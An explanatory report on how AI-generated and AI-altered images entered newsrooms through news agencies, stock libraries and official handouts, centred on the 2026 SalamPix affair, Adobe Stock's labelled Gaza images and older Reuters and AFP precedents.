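# How synthetic content enters newsrooms through trusted distribution channels

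## How does outside material reach a newsroom, and why is most of it not checked again?

A news outlet's own staff produce only part of what it publishes. The rest comes from outside, including photographs from news agencies, announcements from companies, articles from freelancers, illustrations from online picture catalogues, and finished pages that firms sell in identical form to many papers. A news agency, or wire service, such as AP, AFP, Reuters or the Dutch ANP, supplies news and pictures to other outlets. Editors accept most outside material because they trust the supplier, and they rarely check each piece again before it runs.

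Synthetic content, meaning text, pictures, audio or video that an AI system made or materially altered, now travels the same routes. Some of it is fabricated, in that it presents an invented person, quotation, event or scene as real. A reader may well doubt a fabricated photograph on an anonymous social media account. But the same photograph in an agency's database carries the agency's credit, which an editor on deadline takes as a sign that somebody has already checked it.

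### The supply routes

Six routes bring in most of this material. At every handover somebody vouches for something, though often for less than the next person assumes.

| Route | Who hands over to whom | Who vouches for what | What the receiver usually takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency pictures | Photographer to agency to partner agency to outlet | The photographer for the picture, each agency for the supplier before it | That someone earlier examined the picture |
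| Press releases | Company to press-release wire or PR firm to reporter | The company for its own claims; the wire at most for who its customer is | That the people and events in the release exist |
| Freelance articles | Freelancer to commissioning editor | The freelancer for the reporting and for his or her own identity | That the interviews took place |
| Stock images | Contributor to stock library to picture desk | The contributor for the description, the library mainly for the rights | That the picture shows what the keywords say |
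| Syndicated pages | Writer to syndicator to many outlets | The syndicator for the finished page | That an editor at the syndicator checked it |
| Aggregated stories | Outlet to aggregator to readers, and back to reporters | The original outlet for the story | That a prominent story is a sound one |

Pictures go through the most handovers. Paul Melcher, a former executive at the picture agencies Corbis and Gamma, describes the route on the trade site Kaptur. A photographer files a picture to an agency, which adds a caption. Often a partner agency in another country then picks it up under contract and sells it in its own market, where an outlet licenses it. The picture may also start with an amateur, a social media account, a charity or a government press office. Journalists use the term "handout" for a picture or text that comes from the body it concerns, such as a police force or a palace.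 Melcher writes that at each handover someone ought to ask whether the picture is real and unmodified, and whether it shows what it is said to show.

A supplier may not vouch for everything it distributes. Getty Images draws on more than 488,000 contributors and several hundred partners, from national news agencies to sports bodies, according to its *Editorial Standards*. For partners' pictures, the company says it must "expect and rely upon them to accurately represent the creator of content", though it reserves the right to remove pictures that break its principles. The credit line for its own coverage ends in "/Getty Images", while a partner's ends in "via Getty Images" and one for a picture supplied by NASA ends in "NASA/Handout via Getty Images". An editor who knows the code can tell from the word "via" that Getty's own news staff did not produce the picture independently.

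The contract gives the editor even less assurance. In Getty Images' *Content License Agreement*, as updated in April 2026, the company warrants that the buyer's use will not infringe copyright, except for handouts. It does not warrant the accuracy of captions, keywords or metadata (the data fields stored with a file). Apart from some further warranties about legal rights, it supplies everything "as is". A newspaper that licenses a war photograph on these terms gets a warranty about copyright but is itself responsible for establishing whether the scene took place.

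Text tends to reach a newsroom without the evidence behind it. A freelancer keeps the notes and recordings, and the commissioning editor sees the polished copy. Press-release wires, which companies pay to distribute their announcements to newsrooms, websites and financial terminals, carry those companies' claims much as they were written. Reporters also post requests for expert comment on journalist-request services, where the people who reply vouch for themselves.

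Syndicators sell one article or page to many outlets, so a single editor's lapse reaches all of them. Aggregators, which collect and rank other publishers' stories, then bring these stories back into newsrooms, because reporters read them too. A reporter who finds the same claim on three sites may count three confirmations when all three sites ran the same syndicated text.

News and publicity sometimes come from the same company. Belga and ANP's *Belgaimage en ANP Foto bundelen krachten* (2025) describes ANP as the independent supplier of news to Dutch media, and says its business arm sells communications and PR services to government and companies. In the same announcement, ANP and Belga, the Belgian national agency, said they would combine their picture collections in one central database, with a shared platform for customers from autumn 2026. This gives customers more pictures, but it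 also makes any bad picture that enters the database available to more of them.

### Vetting the source and checking the item

Newsrooms and agencies can protect themselves by vetting the source or by checking the item. Vetting means deciding once that a supplier is reliable and then accepting what it sends. Checking means examining a particular picture, quotation or article before using it. They do a good deal of vetting and comparatively little checking, mostly because they can vet a supplier once but would have to check every item separately.

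According to Melcher's figures, ANP handles around 60,000 pictures a day from 129 partner agencies. Spending 30 seconds on each picture would take 500 hours of labour a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts, including weekends. Vetting the agencies would take far less time. A full 40-hour week investigating each of the 129 partners would add up to 5,160 hours, about the same as ten days of 30-second checks, and the work would not have to be repeated every day.

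Half a minute also leaves little time for checking. In March 2026 a photograph circulated of an American pilot on his knees before a Kuwaiti man, moments after parachuting from his jet. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026), in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, describe how AFP's fact-checkers examined it. They ran the picture through detection tools, matched it to a video of the same scene, used satellite imagery to confirm the location, compared it with reports of planes shot down that day, and found an earlier copy on Telegram. No desk could do all of this for 600 pictures, let alone 60,000.

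Outlets that receive this material face similar numbers. Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international broadcaster, received an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day in early 2026, according to *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026). Checking each one for 30 seconds would take nearly 1,170 hours a day. Some pictures probably arrive more than once, through different agencies.

The volume of material is a weaker excuse for an outlet than for an agency. An agency offers its customers most of what it takes in, whereas a broadcaster publishes a small fraction of what arrives and could in principle check only the pictures it is about to use, but it often lacks the time. In a war, Melcher writes, editors need pictures within minutes, few photographers can get close, and the first credible picture to reach the desk is usually published. German courts have made some allowance for this through what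 lawyers call the agency privilege, which generally lets an outlet rely on a recognised agency's material without verifying it again.

Each extra link in the chain adds protection only if it checks pictures independently. Suppose, for illustration, that four links each examine a picture and each misses one fake in ten. One fake in 10,000 then reaches the reader. If the last three links trust the first instead of checking, one fake in ten gets through. Melcher estimates that the chain holds for about 99.9% of pictures, but he cites no measurement. If that figure were exact, the remaining 0.1% of ANP's intake would come to 60 pictures a day.

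Vetting also goes out of date. An agency judges a supplier when it signs the contract, but the supplier may later take on new sources or lower its standards. The Iranian agency SalamPix was already an accepted supplier when its AI-generated pictures reached newsrooms across Europe in 2026.

### Four kinds of material

People use "AI fake" for things that have little in common, including accurate text written with AI help, a real photograph altered by AI, a scene made entirely by AI, and a fabrication made without any AI.

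Accurate text written with AI help is synthetic, but it doesn't mislead readers about the facts. Getty Images bans AI editing tools from its editorial pictures, except for limited retouching of staged portraits, but allows AI in writing, transcribing or translating captions if a person reviews the result. Readers can be misled when the software supplies facts as well as wording. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, used language models to help write a newsletter for the publisher Mediahuis. NRC found fake quotes in 15 of his 53 pieces and Mediahuis suspended him, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake*. A publisher may reasonably want to know about any use of AI, but those 15 pieces were fabrications because of the invented quotes.

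The image of the kneeling pilot was probably a real photograph of a real event that somebody had sharpened with AI. Media outlets had published the sharp version, in which he appears to have four fingers on each hand. AFP's fact-checkers found that it contained a SynthID, the hidden watermark in images from Google's AI tools. A copy on Telegram was blurry but otherwise identical, and verification tools classified it as real.

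Other alterations change what a viewer believes. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick also describe a picture of a blaze near Erbil airport in Iraq, in which AI had made the fire and smoke column far larger than in the original. In January 2026, an AI-enhanced frame from a video of federal agents shooting Alex Pretti in Minneapolis led some viewers to mistake the phone in his hand for a weapon. Martens (2026) reported in *Witte Huis verspreidt AI-foto van vrouw na ICE-arrestatie* that the White House also circulated an AI-manipulated photograph that month, of a woman after her arrest by immigration agents.

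A photographer may not know that AI has altered a picture. In November 2026 the New York Times told its freelance photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027, the new release of Adobe's editing program, on assignments for the paper. The paper warned that the program's features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users", according to an email cited in *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026). Customers can also use AI to alter a picture after they buy it. Juniper (2026) pointed out in *“Always AI-free” says iStock* that the stock library iStock promises that people made every image in its catalogue, but encourages customers to change those images with AI.

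Some images show scenes made entirely with AI, with no camera involved. On 5 March 2026 De Telegraaf, the largest newspaper in the Netherlands, ran a story about "Tamara Harema", who was supposedly trying to charter an Airbus to bring Dutch people home from the Gulf during the war with Iran. The story was made up and the selfie beside it, apparently taken in a hotel room with the Burj Khalifa behind her, was AI-generated, according to PetaPixel's *Dutch Newspaper Ran AI Photo of Woman Reportedly Fleeing Dubai* (2026). An AI-made official portrait is an awkward case because the person is real but never sat for the picture. Iran's government released a new picture of its supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, in September 2026, and Díaz-Merry (2026), in *La nueva foto oficial del líder supremo de Irán*, found that it was also made with AI.

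Fabrications made without AI include staged scenes, old photographs with new captions, invented interviewees and pictures retouched by hand. AI detectors, which estimate from the content whether an AI system made it, have nothing to find in these. Such fabrications got past news agencies long before image generators existed.

### Two precedents

In August 2006 Reuters sent its clients a photograph of smoke over Beirut after an Israeli air strike. Adnan Hajj, a local stringer (a freelance who supplies an agency), had added smoke with editing software. The picture "slipped through the system", the Reuters photo editor Garry Hershorn said in UPR's *Reuters retracts altered Beirut photo* (2006). An editor had "looked at it and coded it and sent it to our clients", treating it as one more file from a known supplier.

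The first doubts came from outside the agency. According to Pinsent Masons' *Reuters reacts to doctored photos*, a blog called Little Green Footballs questioned the picture, and a Reuters photographer in Canada read the post and alerted his editors. Reuters then checked Hajj's other work and found a second altered picture, of an Israeli F-16 over southern Lebanon. Press Gazette's *Reuters says second Lebanon picture was faked* (2006) reports that he had increased the number of flares falling from the plane from one to three. Hajj denied any deliberate manipulation and said he had been trying to remove dust marks in bad light, according to CBS News' *More Questions About Middle East War Photos*. Removing dust would hardly account for two extra flares. Hershorn thought Hajj had wanted a better picture rather than a political one.

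Reuters withdrew all 920 of the photographer's pictures from its database, though it had identified only two as altered. It had accepted the pictures because it trusted him, and once it no longer did, it had no quick way to tell which of the others were unaltered.

In 2008 AFP distributed a picture supplied by a party to the event it showed. On 9 July Sepah News, the media arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, posted a picture of four missiles rising together from a desert range, and AFP took it from the website. The picture made the front pages of the Los Angeles Times, the Financial Times and the Chicago Tribune, and ran on the BBC's and the New York Times's websites, according to a New York Times blog post reproduced by NIAC (2008), an Iranian-American advocacy group. AFP retracted the picture on 10 July as "apparently digitally altered".

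Scientific American's *Is That Iranian Missile Photo a Fake?* describes a nearly identical photograph that AP had meanwhile released, which showed three missiles in the air and, in place of the fourth, a vehicle with its missile still on board. Sepah News replaced its own version that Thursday, according to AP's *Iran’s photo of missile launches was doctored, defense analyst says*. Editors could have avoided the mistake without special software, but only by treating a picture from AFP as a claim by the Revolutionary Guards and waiting for a second picture.

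The F-16 and missile images were both altered from real photographs, so anyone could compare them with the originals, one showing a single flare and the other three missiles. A scene made entirely by AI has no such original.

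## How did AI-made photographs get through picture agencies?

The Iranian agency SalamPix supplied its pictures to Abaca Press, an established French agency. Abaca passed them on to ANP in the Netherlands and to three German databases: ddp, Imago and dpa Picture Alliance, the picture business of the national agency dpa. In February and March 2026, while the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, newsrooms published SalamPix pictures from these databases, and several of the pictures turned out to be AI-made.

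According to Baig and Kietzmann, RTL Nieuws, the Dutch broadcaster RTL's news service, got its SalamPix pictures from ANP, while the magazine Der Spiegel got them from the three German databases. Baig and Kietzmann's employer, DW, had also used SalamPix pictures. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* also lists Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern, Welt, taz, B.Z. and the public broadcasters WDR and Deutschlandfunk.

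Abaca had supplied the same photograph to all three German databases, so a picture editor who found it in all three had no better evidence that it was authentic than one who found it in a single database.

### What the credit line left out

Abaca had worked with SalamPix for at least ten months when the war pictures began to circulate. The online picture catalogue Imagelink Global has photographs from April and June 2025 credited to "SalamPix/ABACAPRESS.COM". The April photographs show Esmail Qaani, a commander in Iran's Revolutionary Guards, at a meeting in the residence of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They may well be genuine, but a photographer presumably needs official permission to work there, and an editor can't tell from the credit whether SalamPix sent someone or passed on a picture from Khamenei's office.

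The credit doesn't name a photographer either. Credits on other pictures from the region in the same catalogue do, such as "Courtney Bonneau/Middle East Images/ABACAPRESS.COM". Although a name is easy to invent, it gives an editor someone to call.

According to The Decoder's summary of Der Spiegel's findings, an Iranian photographer later admitted putting pictures from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards into the agency's system without labelling their source. Abaca's chief executive, Jean-Michel Psaila, acknowledged that SalamPix had done sloppy work. "Sloppy" may be a fair description of a missing label, but it leaves open what Abaca itself had asked about where the pictures came from.

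Because the credits lacked the word "handout", editors had no way of knowing that these pictures were handouts. On Kaptur, Melcher treats the Revolutionary Guards' doctored missile photograph of 2008 as the same trick from the same source. But AFP took that photograph from the Guards' own website and knew whose it was, whereas the agencies and outlets that received SalamPix's pictures through Abaca had no such warning.

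Readers can be more sceptical when they know the source. During the same war the Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the regime, published what it said was a satellite image of a destroyed American radar installation in Qatar. The analyst Tal Hagin exposed it as a Google Earth image altered with AI. Anybody who saw it in the Tehran Times at least knew that one of the warring sides stood to gain from it.

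Propaganda probably doesn't account for all the SalamPix fakes. A picture of an Iranian aircraft carrier would suit the Revolutionary Guards. But SalamPix also distributed an AI-generated picture of a gunman in black, captioned as showing armed security forces firing to suppress demonstrators in Tehran on 8 January 2026. The Guards had little reason to make that one. Amnesty International and other human rights organisations say the Guards played a central role in crushing the protests, in which between 7,000 and 36,500 civilians died by current estimates. Perhaps somebody made the picture to sell, since foreign editors wanted pictures of the crackdown and real ones were dangerous to take. The fake was also plausible, because security forces really had killed protesters.

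Rules against AI pictures did not protect newsrooms here. Der Spiegel regards AI-generated images in news reporting as taboo, and dpa's newsroom rules (2026) generally prohibit AI-generated photos and videos in news. Such rules cover what journalists make or knowingly use. A SalamPix picture arrived from a partner as an ordinary news photograph, so an editor could apply the ban only after recognising that the picture was AI-generated.

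### How the pictures came to light

The first warning came from another agency, Belga, which told ANP that it had doubts about the SalamPix material, Kaptur reports. The two agencies were already preparing a shared picture platform on which each would keep its editorial autonomy, according to CEPIC's *ANP and Belga are joining forces* (2025). That autonomy is valuable if both desks keep judging pictures separately, but if each assumes that the other has checked, they will lose the second opinion that helped to expose SalamPix.

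ANP then examined the pictures' metadata and ran forensic checks. Metadata may record the camera, the time of the exposure and the software that saved the file, so an examiner can look for missing details or details that contradict the caption. Missing metadata proves little, because many programs remove it when they send or resave a picture. Forensic examiners also study the image itself, including the faint pattern of noise that a camera sensor leaves. ANP found several signs that pictures were not authentic, and in early March it removed about 1,000 pictures.

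ANP usually receives 1,000 pictures every 24 minutes, so SalamPix's pictures could have sat in the database without attracting attention.

ANP also alerted RTL Nieuws, which had used three of the pictures on its website and in its app. RTL removed them and published an explanation of which pictures it had removed and why. RTL would have had to catch only those three if it had checked pictures before publishing them.

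ANP's action prompted Der Spiegel to investigate its own coverage. The magazine gave five suspicious pictures to Neuramancer, a German company that specialises in image forensics, which reached these results:

| Picture | Neuramancer's result |
|---|---|
| Iranian aircraft carrier from the air | Probably AI-generated |
| Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba | Probably AI-generated |
| Embassy building in Niger | Probably AI-generated |
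| Explosion in Tehran | Traces of the AI tool Flux 2 |
| Iranian schoolgirls | No sign of AI |

Flux 2 can edit an existing photograph as well as produce a new one, so the traces alone don't show whether the explosion took place. We also can't estimate from these five how many of ANP's 1,000 pictures were fake, because Der Spiegel had picked them out as suspicious. ANP suspected only some of the pictures it removed, so it probably took down genuine ones too, as Reuters presumably did in the Hajj case. That is a real loss, because genuine pictures from inside Iran are scarce.

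The three German agencies blocked SalamPix after ANP had done so. The warning passed from one Abaca customer to the next, from Belgium to the Netherlands and then to Germany. Only Abaca supplied all four databases, so a prompt withdrawal by Abaca could have reached them all at once.

DW searched its own coverage, removed every SalamPix picture and put a correction under each article it changed. Its fact-checkers found many of the faults by enlarging the pictures. In one from February, supposedly of a street in Tehran after a missile strike, the writing on a wall and on a car wasn't in any language. Walls and windows bulged, and a car and a bus in the lower left corner didn't match any existing model. The gunman in the January picture had two different shoes, and his shadow didn't match his body. A piece also seemed to be missing from his right hand, between the thumb and fingers.

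An editor could have seen all this without special software. But DW's staff already suspected the supplier when they found the faults Baig and Kietzmann describe, and DW had published SalamPix pictures before that. An editor choosing among small previews has much less reason to study details such as a man's shoes. DW also notes that people, not AI, had digitally altered some of the pictures, so a search for typical AI errors might have missed those.

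### A suspect picture from 2022

DW and Süddeutsche Zeitung then checked older SalamPix pictures and found irregularities there too. One picture is supposed to show protesters clashing with security forces in the Iranian city of Mahabad in November 2022. Several people in it have deformed fingers, or hands that look carved from wood. The windows of one building don't line up, and the face of a person at the edge is distorted.

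If the picture is AI-made and reached the agencies around the time of the events in its caption, it was available for more than three years before anyone exposed it. Neither condition is certain. DW judged the picture by its visible faults, but odd hands can also appear when somebody sharpens a real photograph with AI, as in the picture of the kneeling American pilot. The date in the caption is only the supplier's claim. However, DW considers these errors typical of the AI tools of late 2022, and somebody who made the picture in 2026 and backdated it would probably have produced better hands.

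In November 2022, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, two of the first widely used image generators, had been open to the public for only a few months, and few picture editors were looking for the mistakes these tools made. By the time editors had learned to look, the Mahabad picture would have been an old file, and an agency that checks pictures only on arrival would have had no reason to check it again. An editor in 2026 who needs a picture of past unrest in Iran may even reasonably think that one from 2022 is safer than one from last week.

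The speed of war helps to explain why nobody stopped the February street scene, but not why the picture of the 8 January gunman stayed in circulation until March or why the Mahabad picture lasted so long. DW found that old picture only because newer ones had discredited its supplier. An equally old fake from a supplier with a good reputation could still be on sale.

### A viral picture with an agency credit

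Two months before the SalamPix affair, an AI-made picture entered the agency trade in a different way. In January 2026, after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, a fake picture of his arrest went viral. The German publisher Funke ran it in some of its titles, with a credit to ddp and the American picture agency Polaris.

French agencies call a picture they acquire from a third party a *récup*, according to Kaptur. Such pictures are useful because a passer-by with a phone is often closer to the news than any photographer. But the agency has to find out who took the picture. Otherwise it puts its name on something that anyone could have copied from the internet, and a newspaper that would have hesitated over an anonymous post sees a professional credit instead.

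The Maduro picture should have been easier to stop than the SalamPix ones. Because there were many copies online, an editor could have tried to trace it to the first person who posted it, then asked that person for the original file and how they came to be at the arrest. An editor who asked where a SalamPix picture came from already had an answer, because it came from a supplier that Abaca had accepted. An agency can deal with one viral picture by withdrawing it and tightening its rules for acquired material, but once it loses confidence in a supplier, it has to reconsider everything that supplier ever sent.

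German picture agencies discussed such cases with others in the industry on 5 June 2026. Their trade association, the BVPA, followed with a position paper, *Vertrauen in visuelle Informationen sichern* (2026), which maintains that nobody can realistically guarantee the authenticity of every picture. The association says that agencies check origin, metadata and plausibility, while verification and the decision to publish remain central tasks of the picture desks. It adds that customers who expect higher standards must be prepared to provide the resources.

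The association represents the sellers, so it has an interest in this division of labour. It is right to say that an agency can't promise perfection and that a newspaper chooses what it prints. But newspapers pay agencies partly for their judgement, and the agency privilege generally lets them rely on it. If the agency leaves verification to the newspaper while the newspaper relies on the agency, a picture can be published without either having checked it.

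The checks that BVPA lists would also have worked better in some cases than in others. Maduro really was under arrest, so a picture of the arrest was plausible, and checking where it came from would have been far more useful than checking its plausibility. For the SalamPix pictures, an origin check that stopped at Abaca's name would have found nothing wrong. ANP needed metadata and forensic work to show that there was a problem.

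### Altered pictures from official sources

An editor can correctly identify the source of a handout and still publish a fake. In May 2026, British newspapers and the New York Post mistook an altered "drag" picture from the Thai police for a real one. If a reporter had called to ask whether the picture was theirs, the police would truthfully have said yes. It is more useful to ask whether anybody has altered the picture, and then request the original file.

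Police pictures are especially hard to verify because reporters seldom attend an arrest or a raid, so there may be no independent photograph to compare with the official one. The police force is often the source for the written story too, so a match between the picture and the press statement is not independent confirmation. Amusing pictures carry a further risk, because an editor may not think a light story is worth an hour's checking.

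The credit "handout" helps with only part of this problem. It identifies who supplied a picture, information that was missing from SalamPix's material, but not how the supplier made it. When Iran released the AI-made official portrait of Mojtaba Khamenei that Díaz-Merry examined in September 2026, the source was clear. An outlet could show the portrait as a picture issued by the Iranian government if the caption explained that it was made with AI, but could not properly use it as a photograph of what Khamenei looked like that month. Agencies faced a milder version of the problem in 2024, when they withdrew Kensington Palace's edited family photograph of the Princess of Wales.

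Official alterations are easiest to prove when independent photographers were present. In September 2026 Donald Trump posted an altered picture of the Chinese president Xi Jinping's arrival, and AFP compared it with its own photographs of the arrival. AP's photograph had served the same purpose for the Iranian missile picture in 2008. This method doesn't depend on recognising the marks of any particular AI tool, so it should continue to work as the tools improve. However, it requires an agency to have had a photographer at the event, and the buyers of SalamPix's pictures had none in Tehran.

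## How do AI images in stock libraries end up illustrating news?

The picture agencies that distributed SalamPix's fakes apparently did not know they were selling AI images. Some stock libraries, the online catalogues that license ready-made pictures, sell AI images knowingly and label them. These images can still be mistaken for photographs on a news site, because the label is on the library's web page and the buyer downloads only the picture.

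### Editorial and creative pictures

An editorial picture records something that happened, such as a demonstration or a football match. Libraries license it for news but not for advertising, since the people in it haven't signed releases. A creative picture illustrates an idea, and the photographer may have hired the models and arranged the scene. A newspaper needs an editorial picture for a report on a flood, but it may illustrate an article about household debt with a creative picture of a couple frowning at a bill, and few readers will think the couple is really in debt.

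Libraries don't all use the word "editorial" in this sense. Getty Images had about 233 million editorial images and 37 million creative ones, according to *Image Market* (Bauernschmitt, 2026). Adobe Stock has a collection called Illustrative Editorial, which Adobe's *FAQ* says concentrates on conceptual images with real brands and products. A picture of somebody holding a well-known phone could therefore qualify without recording any event. Adobe doesn't allow AI images in that collection. Contributors submit them with the creative pictures and file the photorealistic ones as "Photos".

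A search for a place name in a stock library can return real and AI-made pictures together. In autumn 2023, early in the war between Israel and Hamas, the Australian news site Crikey searched Adobe Stock for "Palestine". The first result was a photorealistic AI image of a missile attack on a city. A search for "Gaza" returned about 13,000 images, more than 3,000 of them labelled as AI, according to The Washington Post's *These look like prizewinning photos. They’re AI fakes* (2023). Several of the top results looked AI-generated but had no label, including pictures of frightened children fleeing a ruined neighbourhood.

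Two changes that summer had made AI images harder to identify in search results. In June an Adobe employee, Hayward (2023), told contributors that they no longer had to put "generative AI" in their titles or keywords, because the site now had a search filter and a label. In July Adobe began to accept photorealistic AI images as photos (*Two updates for submitting generative AI content*, 2023). Until then contributors had to file them as illustrations, so a buyer could avoid most of them by searching only for photos.

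Adobe Stock's filter for excluding AI images works only if buyers use it. One regular customer complained on Adobe's forum of having to find and reset it on every visit. In January 2025 Adobe tried hiding AI images by default, then reversed the change within days. The change dismayed contributors such as SightWasteland (2025), who posted *ATTENTION! Starting today, Adobe Stock hides AI images for customers BY DEFAULT!* Adobe said it periodically tests features on some customers.

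The filter also misses AI images that contributors haven't declared. In the forum post *Adobe stock is no longer fit for professional use* (2025), documentary maker Al Yonder describes downloading ten preview clips for a series that could not use AI and concluding that at least three were AI-generated. We can't infer much about the error rate from one person's judgement of ten clips. Another forum member replied that Adobe checks everything and blocks contributors who systematically evade the rule, but that some AI material gets through and some genuine work gets rejected.

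### How much of each catalogue is AI-made

Lars Bauernschmitt, a professor at Hannover's university of applied sciences, took the totals for the large libraries from their websites on 9 March 2026. He had also surveyed German picture agencies that winter, and twelve disclosed the size of their catalogues.

| Catalogue | Images | AI-generated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Stock | 894 million | 432 million | 48% |
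| Shutterstock | 543 million | 9 million | 1.7% |
| Getty Images | 273 million | Not included in the count | – |
| Twelve German agencies | 20.7 million | 3,050 | 0.015% |

Only two of the twelve German agencies sold AI images; one had 3,000 and the other 50. The sample is small, and dpa Picture Alliance, one of the agencies that distributed SalamPix's pictures, paid for the study. The figures also cover only images declared as AI-made, so an agency with SalamPix fakes in its database would have counted them as ordinary photographs. Adobe's 432 million, by contrast, include illustrations that nobody would mistake for photographs.

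The photographer Robert Kneschke counted 8.5 million AI images on Adobe Stock in May 2023, or 2.5% of the total, and 313 million in April 2025, or nearly half, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). Adobe disputed the percentage, but Bauernschmitt found almost the same one eleven months later, using the totals on Adobe's site.

### What the libraries accept

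Adobe Stock accepts AI images from contributors who have the necessary rights. Under Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, as updated in June 2026, contributors must tick a box marked "Created using generative AI tools". They may not use prompts, titles or keywords that imply the picture shows an actual newsworthy event.

Contributors must also declare a photograph if they used AI to add a new subject or significantly change a person. They do not have to declare it if they used AI to extend the background or remove "distracting objects or people". Removing a passer-by will seldom matter to an advertiser, but it could matter a good deal in a picture of a demonstration. A buyer who has filtered out AI images would still see that picture.

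Shutterstock refuses AI images from contributors. According to its *Content Policy Updates*, it can't assign ownership of such an image to one person, and usually can't verify which AI model made it or whether the artists behind the training data were paid. These concerns are about rights, and the company still sells AI images of its own. It adds pictures that customers make with its generator to its collection for others to license, and these presumably make up most of the 9 million. In 2023 The Washington Post found more than 130 labelled AI images in the collection under "Gaza", though few were as photorealistic as Adobe's.

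Getty Images and its sister library iStock do not accept files that contributors created or modified with generative AI, apart from limited retouching with AI tools. The photographers' cooperative Magnum Photos keeps synthetic images out of its archive and distribution system, as it announced in *A Message on A.I* (2024). A picture desk that buys only from libraries like these has a much smaller problem than one that uses Adobe Stock, but it still relies on their staff to spot undeclared AI images.

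### How the Gaza explosion lost its label

The first picture in Crikey's search was titled "Conflict between Israel and Palestine generative AI". The contributor had declared that it was AI-generated, and Adobe marked it as "generated with AI" on its site. A handful of small online news outlets, blogs and newsletters still published it without telling readers that it was AI-made.

A label can disappear in a few ordinary steps:

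1. The contributor ticks the AI box, and Adobe puts a label beside the picture on its website.
2. The buyer licenses the picture and downloads the file, but the visible label stays on Adobe's page.
3. Somebody uploads the file to the outlet's publishing system and writes a caption. If a colleague chose the picture, this person may never have seen Adobe's page.
4. The outlet publishes the picture with a credit line.
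5. Other sites copy it from the outlet, and their editors have no reason to look at Adobe Stock.

An outlet can follow the credit rules exactly and still omit the AI label. For editorial use, Adobe (2026) requires a credit with the contributor's name followed by "/stock.adobe.com", but no mention of AI. Readers are used to seeing a photographer's name there, so they will probably assume the contributor is a photographer. The file's metadata may identify it as AI-made, but readers don't normally see metadata.

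A reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture online, might not have settled an editor's doubts. When Crikey put AI images from Adobe Stock through Google's version, it got similar real photographs, which an editor in a hurry could take as confirmation that the images were real. But in November 2023 DW's fact-checkers used the method to establish that the site Newsbreak was showing an AI image from Adobe without a label. They also found that the European Parliament's research service had used one of Adobe's AI images, without labelling it, to illustrate an online text about the conflict. A reporter might well trust a picture from a parliamentary research service more than one from a blog.

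The German regional site Nordhessen-Journal also published AI images of the war, apparently believing they were authentic stock photographs, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *Photographic truth?*. Most of the known cases from 2023 involve outlets of this size or smaller, and The Washington Post found no sign that the explosion picture had misled large numbers of people. Larger outlets may simply have had news agency pictures of Gaza already. Still, 23.6% of the media in Bauernschmitt's survey, which also covered advertising and PR, had unintentionally published AI images at least once.

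Tony Elkins, who teaches at the journalism organisation Poynter, told The Washington Post that small outlets use stock pictures for news to save money. Media companies have cut their visual staff since the 2008 recession, and stock images are cheap.

### Adobe's defence and its new rules

Adobe first responded that the images were properly labelled as AI-generated, both when contributors submitted them and when they went on sale, according to a spokesperson in Vice's *Adobe Is Selling AI-Generated Images of Violence in Gaza and Israel*. Adobe also told The Washington Post that it intended such images only as conceptual illustrations, not as photojournalism.

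This is a reasonable defence of much of what stock libraries sell. The couple frowning at a bill were probably models, and an AI-made couple would mislead readers no more about household debt. DW's fact-checkers also distinguished abstract subjects, such as future technologies, from real events such as the war in Gaza. But one photorealistic AI image on Adobe Stock was titled "Wounded Israeli woman clings to military man, begging for help", and it is hard to see what it could illustrate except the war itself. Kirschner (2023) reported in *AI-generated Adobe stock images depicting the Israel and Palestine conflict* that some pictures like this had an AI notice only in the fine print.

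Craig Peters, the chief executive of Getty Images, criticised Adobe for relying on artists to label their own work, especially since anyone who uses the images can easily remove the labels. Although Peters runs a competitor, he was right about the labels. The explosion picture had one, but readers of the sites that published the picture never saw the label.

In late November 2023, Adobe told contributors that it now prohibited AI images with titles implying that they showed an actual newsworthy event (Hayward, 2023, *Clarification on generative AI submission guidelines*). Adobe also promised clearer labels for buyers and planned to attach Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin, to AI images that customers download, according to Đuđić's *Adobe Stock sharpens rules over AI images illustrating real events*. The explosion picture disappeared from the site, but a day after the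 announcement The Washington Post found thousands of AI images still there, including some without labels.

The ban on titles that name real events makes it harder to find an AI picture by searching for a particular war, but it doesn't necessarily remove the picture. The same image titled "ruined city at dusk" would probably comply, and an outlet could still put it above a story about Gaza.

Adobe's rules for buyers are less clear. Light Stalking quotes a company statement that its stock content "should never be used in journalistic mediums to depict newsworthy events". Adobe (2024) then said that publishers must always clearly mark stock content used editorially and may not use it to deceive. But the January 2026 product terms explicitly ban misleading use only for items designated "editorial use only", and contributors can't submit AI images to Adobe's editorial collection.

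In the same 2024 statement, Adobe said that it had tripled its moderation team and that an expanded audit had led it to reclassify or remove more than 100,000 items. By early 2025 the library was accepting more than 29 million AI images a month, according to Kneschke, which is about 100,000 every two and a half hours.

### Pictures of poverty

A rule about newsworthy events does little to restrict pictures of hunger or hardship that aren't tied to a particular place. In 2025 Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, called such AI-made pictures "poverty porn 2.0" in an article for The Lancet. Fairpicture's *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI* (2023) describes the original "poverty porn" as content that sensationalises or objectifies people in poverty or crisis.

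PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025) reports that searches for "poverty" on the stock libraries Adobe Stock and Freepik returned scores of AI images, and that every result on Freepik was AI-made. One picture on sale purported to show a young mother cradling her child in the chaos of an African war, but Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, noticed that the cafe behind her was perfectly intact.

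Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, said that customers drive the demand and that resisting it is "like trying to dry the ocean". Libraries can still decide what to sell, as Getty and Magnum have, although customers they turn away could easily generate the picture elsewhere.

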